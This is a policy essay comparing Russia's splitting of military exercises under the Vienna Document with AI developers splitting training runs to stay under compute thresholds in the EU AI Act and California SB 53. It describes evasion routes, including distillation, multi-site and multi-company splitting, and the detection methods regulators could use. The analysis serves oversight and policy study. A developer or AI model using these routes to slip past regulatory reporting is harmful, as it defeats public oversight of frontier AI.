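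Shakirov, writing in 2019, gives a fuller case for the Russian position. He considers the link between confidence-building measures and limits on weapons justified by history, because the two had developed together, mostly in periods of cooperation. In the Russian view, a new edition in a time of confrontation would have wrongly suggested that cooperation was continuing. But he warns that letting the Vienna Document decay would harm Russia, which uses it to watch NATO. He advises Moscow to consider proposals on military contacts and data exchange, and to refuse intrusive ones such as missions that the state concerned cannot block. He also writes that Russia should ask for something in return, including information on NATO's rotating forces, measures covering navies, and inspections of American missile defence bases in Europe.

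He also lists steps Russia could take without amending the Vienna Document, such as allowing full observation of one exercise and being more open about its surprise readiness checks. Either step would have addressed a real Western complaint with little sacrifice by Russia, though neither would have committed it to doing the same the next year.

### Where the Vienna Document stands in late 2026

The 2011 edition of the Vienna Document is still the latest, according to the OSCE's *Key documents*. Russia suspended its participation in January 2022, citing the pandemic, and ended it for good that March, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (December 2025). Russia told the Forum's chair in a letter of 16 January 2023 that it would not provide data on its armed forces for that year, the news site Mamul.am reported.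 Graef records in *From crisis to strategy* (2025) that Ukraine has also left the annual data exchange.

Armenia and Azerbaijan apply the rules only in part. Most other states continue to apply them, and the German Federal Foreign Office reports many inspections and other measures in the rest of the OSCE area, some under bilateral arrangements. A Russian return would have been a major diplomatic event, so this is probably still the situation in October 2026.

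Belarus announced Zapad-2025 to all the participating states and still asks to inspect NATO countries, but EU and NATO members have ruled out inspecting Belarus or Russia under a policy of "no business as usual". Even if Russia accepted inspectors again, those governments would first have to decide to send them.

Graef wants the OSCE to reconsider its rules on announcing and observing exercises, but the Forum cannot reach consensus. He recalls that neutral states, especially Finland, revived the talks in 1969 and again in the early 1980s, when they seemed close to collapse. Switzerland, another neutral state, holds the OSCE chair in 2026.

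## Could an AI developer stay under a compute reporting threshold by splitting a training run?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) laws, like the Vienna Document, depend on size. The European Union and California place duties on developers who use more than a set amount of computing to train a model. A developer might therefore do what Russia did with its exercises and divide one large training run into parts that each fall below the limit. Splitting or altering computing work to avoid a size-based rule is called compute structuring.

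A developer probably can't avoid either law by dividing a run between sites or stages, because both count the total compute that goes into one model. The law is less settled when a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, or when separate companies each do part of the work.

### What training compute measures

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that computers adjust gradually as they process training data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in operations per second, is like the car's speed.

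The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. A developer can multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one example, a language model took 370,000 hours of chip time. Each chip could do at most 989 trillion operations a second and ran at about half that speed, which gives roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. For some large language models, the developer can instead multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text) and by six. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

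Lawmakers base thresholds on training compute mainly because it is a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers have found that models perform better, in a fairly regular way, when trained with more compute and data. Compute also has practical advantages, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre. A developer can estimate it before the model exists, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and it rises with cost, so a threshold mostly affects wealthy companies.

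Training compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that, every nine months, better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling the compute would. Models trained just under a fixed threshold therefore become more capable over time, even if nobody is trying to avoid the rule. The article recommends using a threshold as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

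### What each law counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider, normally the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft or attack. It may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must prove this.

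The Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, and the European Commission reads that word broadly. In its view, a model's life starts with the large pre-training run, which gives the model general abilities. Later work on the model by the provider, or by others on its behalf, belongs to the same model. The provider should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

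- **Training data:** If the provider generates its own data and does not publish them, it counts the compute for generating them. A provider that generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count all 100.
- **Existing weights:** If it merges several models, or starts from the weights of an earlier one, it counts the compute that went into those weights.
- **Exclusions:** It need not count tests of the finished model, experiments that only taught its staff something, or the training of a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from.

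The provider has to estimate the training compute before the large pre-training run starts and keep checking the estimate afterwards. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and under them, fines would start on 2 August 2026.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed on 29 September 2025, has a threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on selected data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator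 of AI* explains that the duties apply to anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The United States was the first to put a compute threshold into force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to make developers report their training plans, safety test results and protective measures for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order also had a reporting threshold for large computing clusters, which applied regardless of the models trained on them. The department proposed detailed rules in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order after he took office in January 2025.

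| Rule | Threshold | What counts | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 FLOP | all compute that adds to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions | the provider that puts the model on the EU market |
| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations | the original run and all later material changes | anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | more than 10^26 operations | training, with no rule on fine-tuning | the developer, with a separate trigger for computing clusters |
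| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | training, or fine-tuning of a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | the developer |

All four rules set thresholds per model, although the duties fall on the company. None sets a threshold for a training run in isolation, and only the executive order also set one for clusters.

### One run in three equal parts

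Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Running at half their top speed, 30,000 of the chips in the Commission's example would complete it in about 94 days. The developer could place 10,000 chips at each of three data centres, and each site would do 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Rule | Compared with 10^26 | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all compute behind the model | 1.2 × 10^26, above the threshold | 12 times the threshold |
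| Look at each facility | 4 × 10^25 each, below the threshold | each facility is at four times the threshold |

Under a rule that adds up the compute, splitting the run among the three sites makes no difference, whether they work at the same time or one after another, and even if they belong to three different cloud companies. The Commission's formula sums the chips and the hours and does not include location. California's definition, as Orrick summarises it, also depends only on the quantity of computing.

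If a rule applied California's threshold to each facility separately, it would not cover the run, since each site does only 40 per cent of the threshold amount. Each site would still exceed the EU's lower threshold. Lowering a threshold makes splitting harder but does not prevent it, as with the 5,000-troop limit for exercises.

The trigger for clusters in Executive Order 14110 differed from a facility rule of this kind because it depended on how much capacity a company had in a cluster, whatever the company used the machines for. Splitting a run among existing machines would not have affected it, though spreading out the machines themselves might have. The 10^26 threshold for models also applied, so a developer below one trigger could still have been above the other.

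### Dividing by training stage

Developers already train models in stages. After pre-training, they fine-tune the model to follow instructions, specialise in a subject or refuse harmful requests. A rule that covered only pre-training would miss these later stages, and this gap would matter more each year. Erben and colleagues mention an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on the stages after pre-training.

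*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examined whether a developer could use fine-tuning to stay under a compute threshold. It found that Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted, and that the AI Act probably counted it, because of the word "cumulative". California's vetoed SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning only if the model was already above the threshold. SB 53 counts later training stages from the start, so California has closed that gap.

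They proposed counting fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, whether in one instalment or several, because most fine-tuning uses less than 1 per cent and rarely gives a model new general abilities. At the end of 2024, the website Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's openly available model, more than any regulator could track.

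The 15 per cent comes from published data on how a model's error rate falls as compute rises. Error measurements vary by about 1 per cent by chance, so an improvement has to reach about 2 per cent before one can be confident it is real. In those data, error is roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.15, so a 2 per cent improvement needs 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144 times the compute. The extra 14.4 per cent was rounded up to 15.

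The derivation is clear, but the rule has a gap near the threshold. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and add 14 per cent in fine-tuning, and the total would exceed 10^26 but not count under the rule. The paper also says that the rule would bring models of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP within the American threshold. On a plain reading it would not, because such a model would need another 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning to reach 10^26, more than five times its original training compute.

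Under the European Commission's approach, the original provider counts all compute, however little, while an independent company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which the Commission's *General FAQ* says will happen only in exceptional cases. This protects hobbyists and small firms without giving the original developer any allowance for work on its own model.

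### Reusing an earlier model

Developers can also build on a model they already have. One technique, called model expansion, adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training, which can take less compute than training from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos expected the AI Act to count both the old and the new compute. Under the Commission's later guidelines, a provider that starts from existing weights must also count the compute used to produce them.

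That does not account for the compute saved by expansion. If expansion produces the same abilities with less compute, an accurate total may still be below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20 to 76 per cent and suggested lowering the thresholds for expanded models to half, or to a fifth if regulators want to be cautious. But the range is wide, and the 76 per cent figure comes from a small image model, not a language model. A single lower threshold would treat a developer that saved 20 per cent as if it had saved far more.

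They made a similar argument about inference, the computing a model does each time it answers a request. A developer can get better answers by letting a model work longer on each one instead of training it more. They wanted regulators to convert the extra inference into an equivalent amount of training compute. They acknowledged that the problem might be smaller than it seems, because longer inference makes every answer cost more. The conversion would also be hard to enforce for mathematics and coding, where the gains are largest and regulators would have to watch hundreds of smaller models.

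### The distillation question

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can become much better than its own training compute would suggest. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a case in which a developer trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student below the threshold.

The two laws treat that case differently. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training the teacher, whether or not it releases that model, so it would have duties even if the student did not count as a frontier model. The EU's duties concern models on the EU market. The Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others, but the guidelines do not specify whether training a student is such a process.

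Under the guidelines, the provider of the student model need not count the compute used to train the teacher, but it must count the compute the teacher used to generate the training data, unless those data are public. Generating the data normally takes far less compute than training the teacher, so most of the total compute still goes uncounted.

Another passage of the guidelines may conflict with this exclusion. It lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins, and it treats everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as development of the same model. On that reading, a student model that a company distils from its own teacher model might be a later version of the teacher, with the same duties. The Commission may have meant the exclusion only for counting, but a court would have to reconcile the two passages if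 a company relied on one of them.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed two remedies. Regulators could cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, or set a threshold ten times lower for models made by distillation and similar methods. The tenfold figure is on the high side. It is based partly on students that are up to ten times smaller than their teachers but not necessarily as capable, and partly on experiments with game-playing and similar agents. In the comparison of language models that the paper reproduces, the best students matched ordinary models with 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

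Covering every student model would be simpler, but the rule would then also apply to much smaller developers. The paper's example is Orca, which learned from OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT and was developed by a team of six. GPT-4's training compute was probably about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so under this rule the EU would have had to treat those six people much like OpenAI.

### Dividing the work between companies

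Several companies could split a run by each training the same model part of the way and passing it on. To identify the provider, the Commission looks first at who puts the finished model on the market. If company A pays company B to develop a model and sells it under A's name, A is the provider and B's compute counts toward the threshold. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though the Commission decides case by case.

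If the companies are truly independent, the one-third rule applies. In the example of three equal parts, the second company would use as much compute as the first, which is three times the level at which it becomes a provider itself. The first company's 4 × 10^25 FLOP would already exceed the EU threshold, so the Commission would presume that the second company's model did too.

California's rule is harder to apply here. As Orrick summarises it, the rule counts operations by model rather than by company, so the third company would probably have trained a frontier model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, although it performed only 4 × 10^25 of them. The first two companies would have no model above 10^26 and might have no duties under the rule.

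Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, suggest treating companies in a formal partnership as a single developer. Otherwise, they write, partners could pass a half-trained model from one to another by publishing its weights. They would let developers leave out the compute behind models that others have published for free, because anyone can use those models and it is often impossible to find out how much compute went into them. But a developer would have to count the compute behind models it had published itself within about the last six months. Their definition of a partnership depends on a contract or similar agreement, so it could be hard to apply to an informal understanding between two companies.

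### The dispute over what to count

Casper and colleagues want developers to count all the compute in a project, including teacher models, failed attempts and discarded versions. They object to guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to leave out discarded branches and repeated calculations. They think a narrow rule encourages companies to move work into categories that do not count.

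The choice makes a large difference. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' spending on the final training of released models with their total spending on research computing.

| Company | Period of research spending | Research computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
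| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6 per cent |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 per cent |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 per cent |

Counting everything could therefore multiply a company's total by four to ten. The true factor is probably lower, because the figures measure spending rather than operations, and chips tend to stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run. The totals also cover all of a company's research, which a rule would have to divide among its models, even though a general experiment on training methods may benefit several models or none.

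The Commission's position falls between these two. It counts discarded data samples but excludes teacher models, exploratory research and repeated calculations. Erben and colleagues prefer to count by default all compute that directly changes a released model's parameters, with defined exceptions. They expect developers to respond to any definition with designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose, so regulators would have to revise it often. They also recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the current one covers too many older models. This would let a developer use ten times as much compute while staying below the threshold.

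A developer close to a threshold might also skip training that makes its model refuse criminal requests, if that training would push its total compute over the threshold. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that reduces risk without improving the model's abilities, if the developer justifies the exemption in an auditable report. The Commission's rule counts any compute that directly changes the parameters, so it exempts testing a model for dangers but not training it to be safer.

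Casper and colleagues also recommend a separate cost threshold, so that exceeding either the compute or the cost threshold would trigger the rules. A developer can replace costly human-written data with cheap machine-generated data, or the reverse, so a project that is small by one measure may be large by the other. SB 1047 covered a new model only if it exceeded both thresholds, which makes a rule easier to avoid.

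### Counting compute and counting troops

The Vienna Document's test of a "single operational command" depends on who gave the orders, which outsiders could rarely find out. Under compute laws, the test is instead which model the work went into. A developer that wants the benefit of all three parts of a run has to combine them in one set of weights, whereas two battalions that train in the same week leave no common product.

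Troop thresholds apply to the peak number of troops, but compute is counted over a model's whole life, so spreading the work over a year doesn't help a developer stay under the compute threshold.

When several companies are involved, whether one worked "on behalf of the provider", in the Commission's phrase, depends on who directed the work, much as "single operational command" does. This is easier to establish for companies, which usually have contracts and invoices, than for army headquarters. The Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The OSCE has no body that could declare an exercise of 12,700 troops open to observers because it resembled a larger one.

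California's legislators accepted a gap of this kind in *California SB 53* (2025). The law states that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

A reported figure just below the threshold is weaker evidence of avoidance for compute than for troops. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so a provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used slightly more than 10^25. The 12,700 troops declared for Zapad-2017 were about 2 per cent below the observation threshold, and an army knows how many soldiers it has sent much more precisely than a provider knows how much compute it has used.

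### Known cases

Pistillo and Villalobos describe loopholes that developers could use, but they do not accuse any developer of using one to avoid a law. At the end of 2024 they knew of no model above the American threshold of 10^26 operations, so developers then had little reason to evade it. About 20 models appeared to be above the EU threshold.

The nearest examples concern motives other than avoiding a threshold. Casper and colleagues criticise as misleading DeepSeek's report that its V3 model cost less than $6 million, because the figure left out the cost of R1, which they describe as V3's teacher. Denain and Wu cite a statement by the American developer Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation. If that is accurate, MiniMax benefited from compute that nobody would count towards its own models, but its evident purpose was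 to catch up with a competitor. A developer that distilled a model to save money could end up with the same compute total as one that did it to stay below a threshold, and only the company's planning documents would be likely to reveal its motive.

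## Could a regulator detect a split training run?

The EU and California count all the compute behind a model, however the developer divides the work, but a regulator can count only the work it knows about. A developer that rents computing power from a cloud company leaves records there, and most research on detection starts from those records.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a method for finding split training runs. It compares splitting a run, or "compute structuring", to breaking up a large bank transaction so that no part reaches the amount banks must report.

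### What a cloud company can see

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model. These companies know who their customers are and already record which machines each job uses and for how long, how much data moves between the machines and to the outside, and how much energy the machines use. For privacy reasons, they do not collect the customer's code or training data.

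The method also needs the companies to report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using customer numbers instead of names. It assumes that developers are in a hurry. A typical training run takes about 100 days, and Seferis and Fist assume a developer would accept 18 months at most. They would count detection as a success if it forced an evader to take three years or more, since the most advanced models would have improved by then.

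The assumption about reporting is the furthest from current practice. Seferis and Fist concede that such reporting is only partly in place and call the obstacle political. Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what their customers run, though they have the technical means. In May 2026 Chinese firms could still legally rent advanced chips in American data centres. A bill that could lead to compulsory checks on buyers had passed the House of Representatives but was not yet law.

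### How the method adds up jobs

The cloud company first compares each job with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three or if the customer declares it to be training. A job that exceeds only one or two counts as possible training. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 total operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 in the revoked American order, so that the company also notices parts of a larger run.

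The second step adds up all of one customer's flagged jobs that ran one after another. It also includes jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged a large amount of data, because the parts of one model have to share their results during training. The customer is due for inspection if the total reaches the legal threshold, or if the jobs' combined speed would be enough to train a frontier model in less than three or four years.

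This works much like a rule that counts overlapping military exercises together, but it uses data traffic instead of dates and distances. It includes a speed limit because dividing a run does not make it slower. Completing 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about eleven times the speed needed to do so in three years.

### An argument without an experiment

Seferis and Fist reasoned through the ways of dividing a run but did no experiments, so their paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates. They argue that successive jobs use the same total computing and run at the same speed as one long job. They also argue that the parts of a frontier model that train side by side exchange so much data that the traffic would stand out even after a thousandfold reduction, and that disguising a job can add activity but cannot remove the computing that training requires.

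Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a related idea on nine types of chip: recognising training from readings of its physical effects on the chip, without access to the model or its data. Their program was right in 98.2 per cent of cases overall, but in 43 to 87 per cent on the most difficult workloads, which included disguised ones. Seferis and Fist rely less on recognising what a job is, because their method flags any job that is big enough.

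These limits would cause false alarms. Exceeding the speed limit is enough to trigger an inspection, so a customer who ran 5,000 of the chips in the European Commission's example at half speed for one weekend would be due for one. That customer would have used about 4 × 10^23 operations, less than half a per cent of California's threshold. Seferis and Fist prefer needless inspections to a missed run, and expect them to be affordable because few companies can pay for frontier training. But ordinary business customers could also trigger inspections, and how many would depends on the limits, most of which the paper leaves to the cloud companies.

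They say the method would fail if frontier models could one day be trained in separate parts that barely need to communicate. The experiments they cite used four servers with eight chips each, far too few to show whether this would work at the frontier. They also expect better algorithms to cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, so regulators would have to revise the limits regularly. The method also would not detect someone removing the safeguards from a published model, which takes little compute.

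A company with its own data centres would also be reporting on itself. Erben and colleagues, writing about verification in general, note that cloud records are less useful when the developer and the cloud company are closely linked or belong to the same firm.

### Checking a declared run and finding an undeclared one

In their study for the Commission's research centre, Erben and colleagues distinguish between a regulator checking the compute that a developer has declared for a model and establishing that nobody has left a model undeclared. Analysts had the same two concerns about Zapad-2017. They asked how many troops were on the announced ranges and whether unannounced units elsewhere belonged to the exercise.

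| Task | Means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check a declared amount | compare estimates from hardware, from the model's size and from energy use | cannot expose false figures that agree with one another |
| Check a declared amount | compare the declaration with cloud companies' records | simple records give only an upper limit |
| Find undeclared runs | require cloud companies to identify large customers | most data centres are outside the EU |
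| Find undeclared runs | map large clusters from public reports, chip sales, satellite images and energy use | shows who could train a large model, not who did |
| Both | infer compute from how well the model performs | better algorithms distort the estimate |
| Both | protect employees who report breaches | depends on someone coming forward |
| Both | use chips that log their own work for inspectors | the technology is not available yet |

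The Commission can already start on the first check, because the AI Act obliges developers to document their training compute, training time and energy use, and lets the Commission request the documents. Erben and colleagues would treat estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. That margin is much wider than the gap between the declared figure for Zapad-2017 and the counts made afterwards.

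Cloud records would allow a more direct check, but about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or get other governments to cooperate. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the records and submit them as proof of compliance. This would do more to help honest developers show that they complied than to expose dishonest ones.

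They point to Biden's executive order as a way to find undeclared runs. It required companies to report clusters with a top speed above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 of the chips in the Commission's example. They consider monitoring without the owner's consent, such as by satellite, to be a last resort for developers whom a regulator suspects of persistent fraud.

### Training spread over many sites

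Mapping large clusters works best if frontier training needs a few enormous data centres. Developers are already spreading training across sites for ordinary reasons, such as the shortage of electricity in any one place, so using several sites is not a sign that they are trying to avoid oversight. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, and Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its sites by fibre.

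Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 newsletter article, argues that this undermines rules based on facilities. If a cloud company has to identify only customers who use a certain amount of compute at one site, a developer can tell from the rule how small to make each part of a run. The article calls this unlikely for leading American companies but raises concerns about other actors. It also concedes that nobody knew whether training could be divided among data centres with different owners. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically if distributed training continues to grow.

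The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that such fears are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train frontier models, even counting all their sites together, and a government could track their chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of computing power across their facilities. Many small data centres would still cost millions or billions of dollars, and the work of laying cables between them would be hard to hide.

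Much of this disagreement arises because one side is discussing buildings and the other companies. Hyperdimensional is right that a regulator can learn little about a company with many buildings from a limit on each building, and Heim and Pilz are right that the regulator can watch the company instead. Because the EU and California count compute per model, the growth of multi-site training mainly affects how a regulator finds a run, not whether the law covers it.

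The optimists' case has two weaknesses. First, it depends on cloud companies sharing information with each other, which is mostly still a proposal. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) calls it relatively straightforward to notice a run spread over one company's data centres but a significant challenge to notice one spread across several companies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. Second, the optimistic literature comes from a small circle. Heim and Fist both co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*. Heim also co-wrote the study for the Commission's research centre, and Fist's paper with Seferis builds on *Governing Through the Cloud*.

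Some researchers, including Rahman (2026) in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, think hidden distributed training is possible. The largest publicly known distributed model that Transformer mentions had 10 billion parameters, about 1/180 of the 1.8 trillion that Hyperdimensional gives for GPT-4. Reinforcement learning could narrow that gap because it requires less communication between chips than pre-training, though Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that this is still poorly understood.

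### Registering small clusters

MIRI, an American research institute, has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely. States led by the United States and China would register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The threshold in Biden's order was more than 6,000 times higher. Only a ban would justify a threshold as low as MIRI's.

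MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a weakness in the first draft. The draft already forbade joining small unregistered clusters into one training network, but a state that found one such cluster could not easily have proved what it was for. MIRI added a second limit, under which clusters must also be registered if their chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount on 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of a secret network and requires five times as many sites. These estimates are rough because they come from a simulation that extends published experiments to much larger scales.

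MIRI also relies on people to report a hidden network. Such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. The agreement would reward and protect those who reported it. The United States and China could inspect sites at random or on suspicion, and inspecting one site might lead to the rest. The parties would first locate nearly all existing AI chips, leaving few for a hidden network. Rahman adds forensic accounting, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds the records of companies that supply data centres, infrared images from aircraft or satellites, and checks of building plans like those the International Atomic Energy Agency makes at nuclear sites.

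MIRI concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. This conclusion depends on a nearly complete initial count of chips and on inspectors being let in.

### Evidence on troops and evidence on compute

Analysts of Zapad used three kinds of evidence that have close counterparts for compute.

| Zapad | Compute | What it can show | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
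| orders for railway wagons | purchases of chips and power | the largest operation possible | treating capacity as use |
| order of battle | inventory of chips and clusters | probable size, from standard strengths | counting a whole unit when only part took part |
| officials' later totals | published performance of a model | that a declared figure may be too low | assuming that both figures measure the same thing |

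The wagons Russia ordered for Belarus in 2017 made up 78 per cent of all those it planned to use for moving troops that year, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor. Analysts who treated the whole order as transport for Zapad overestimated the force, and a regulator that relied on chip purchases could make a similar mistake. Erben and colleagues mention Meta's announced purchase of 350,000 H100 chips. At half speed, these could do about 1.5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, 15 times California's threshold. But companies also use chips to answer users' requests and run experiments, and a chip that one firm owns and another rents could appear in both firms' totals. Electricity records are better evidence than purchases because they reflect how much the machines ran.

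Like a list of units, an inventory of chips doesn't show how much of the total was used. Sutyagin's forecast for 2017 was several times too high for the units he counted at full strength, and a regulator who assumed that a company had used all its research computing for one model could overestimate the training run by a similar factor.

War on the Rocks noted that Russian officials also gave their critics evidence by later describing exercises as far larger than declared. General Gerasimov's figure for the Mulino range in 2021 is a possible example. AI companies have a similar motive to advertise what their models can do. A regulator could estimate a model's compute by comparing its results with those of models whose compute is known. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, a comparison with models two years older would overestimate the compute about ninefold. The method would also overestimate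 the compute of a model trained on another model's outputs.

Outsiders can at least test a published model themselves, whereas nobody could hold Gerasimov's exercise again to count the soldiers.

### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is legal power. The Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation, but OSCE states had no right to see Russia's orders, unit lists or railway records. The Moscow Times reported that when Russia did not invite NATO to Zapad-2021, the alliance called on Russia and Belarus to "act in a predictable and transparent way".

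Companies also leave more records with outsiders than armies do, because a developer's cloud company, chip supplier and electricity supplier each keep their own accounts. Employees who report a breach of the AI Act have legal protection in the EU, while a Russian staff officer who disclosed the real size of Zapad would have risked prison. Evidence of a training run also lasts longer, since troops go home after a week but the trained model and the invoices for training it are still there a year later.

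Compute is harder to watch from a distance, though. A satellite image of a training range can show tanks firing, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a model or answering users' questions. A regulator can use images to find the building and estimate its capacity, but needs records or an inspection to establish what the machines were doing.

The regulator's legal advantage also applies only within its own territory. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that need little or no access to the suspected state from those the state must approve. Most of what analysts learned about the Russian ranges in 2017 came from methods that needed no approval, such as reading official announcements, while Belarus let foreign officers in. A regulator can learn more about a company on its own territory than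 either approach allows. If a foreign government trained a model in secret on machines it owned, other states would again depend on satellite images, purchase records and whatever its officials chose to announce.
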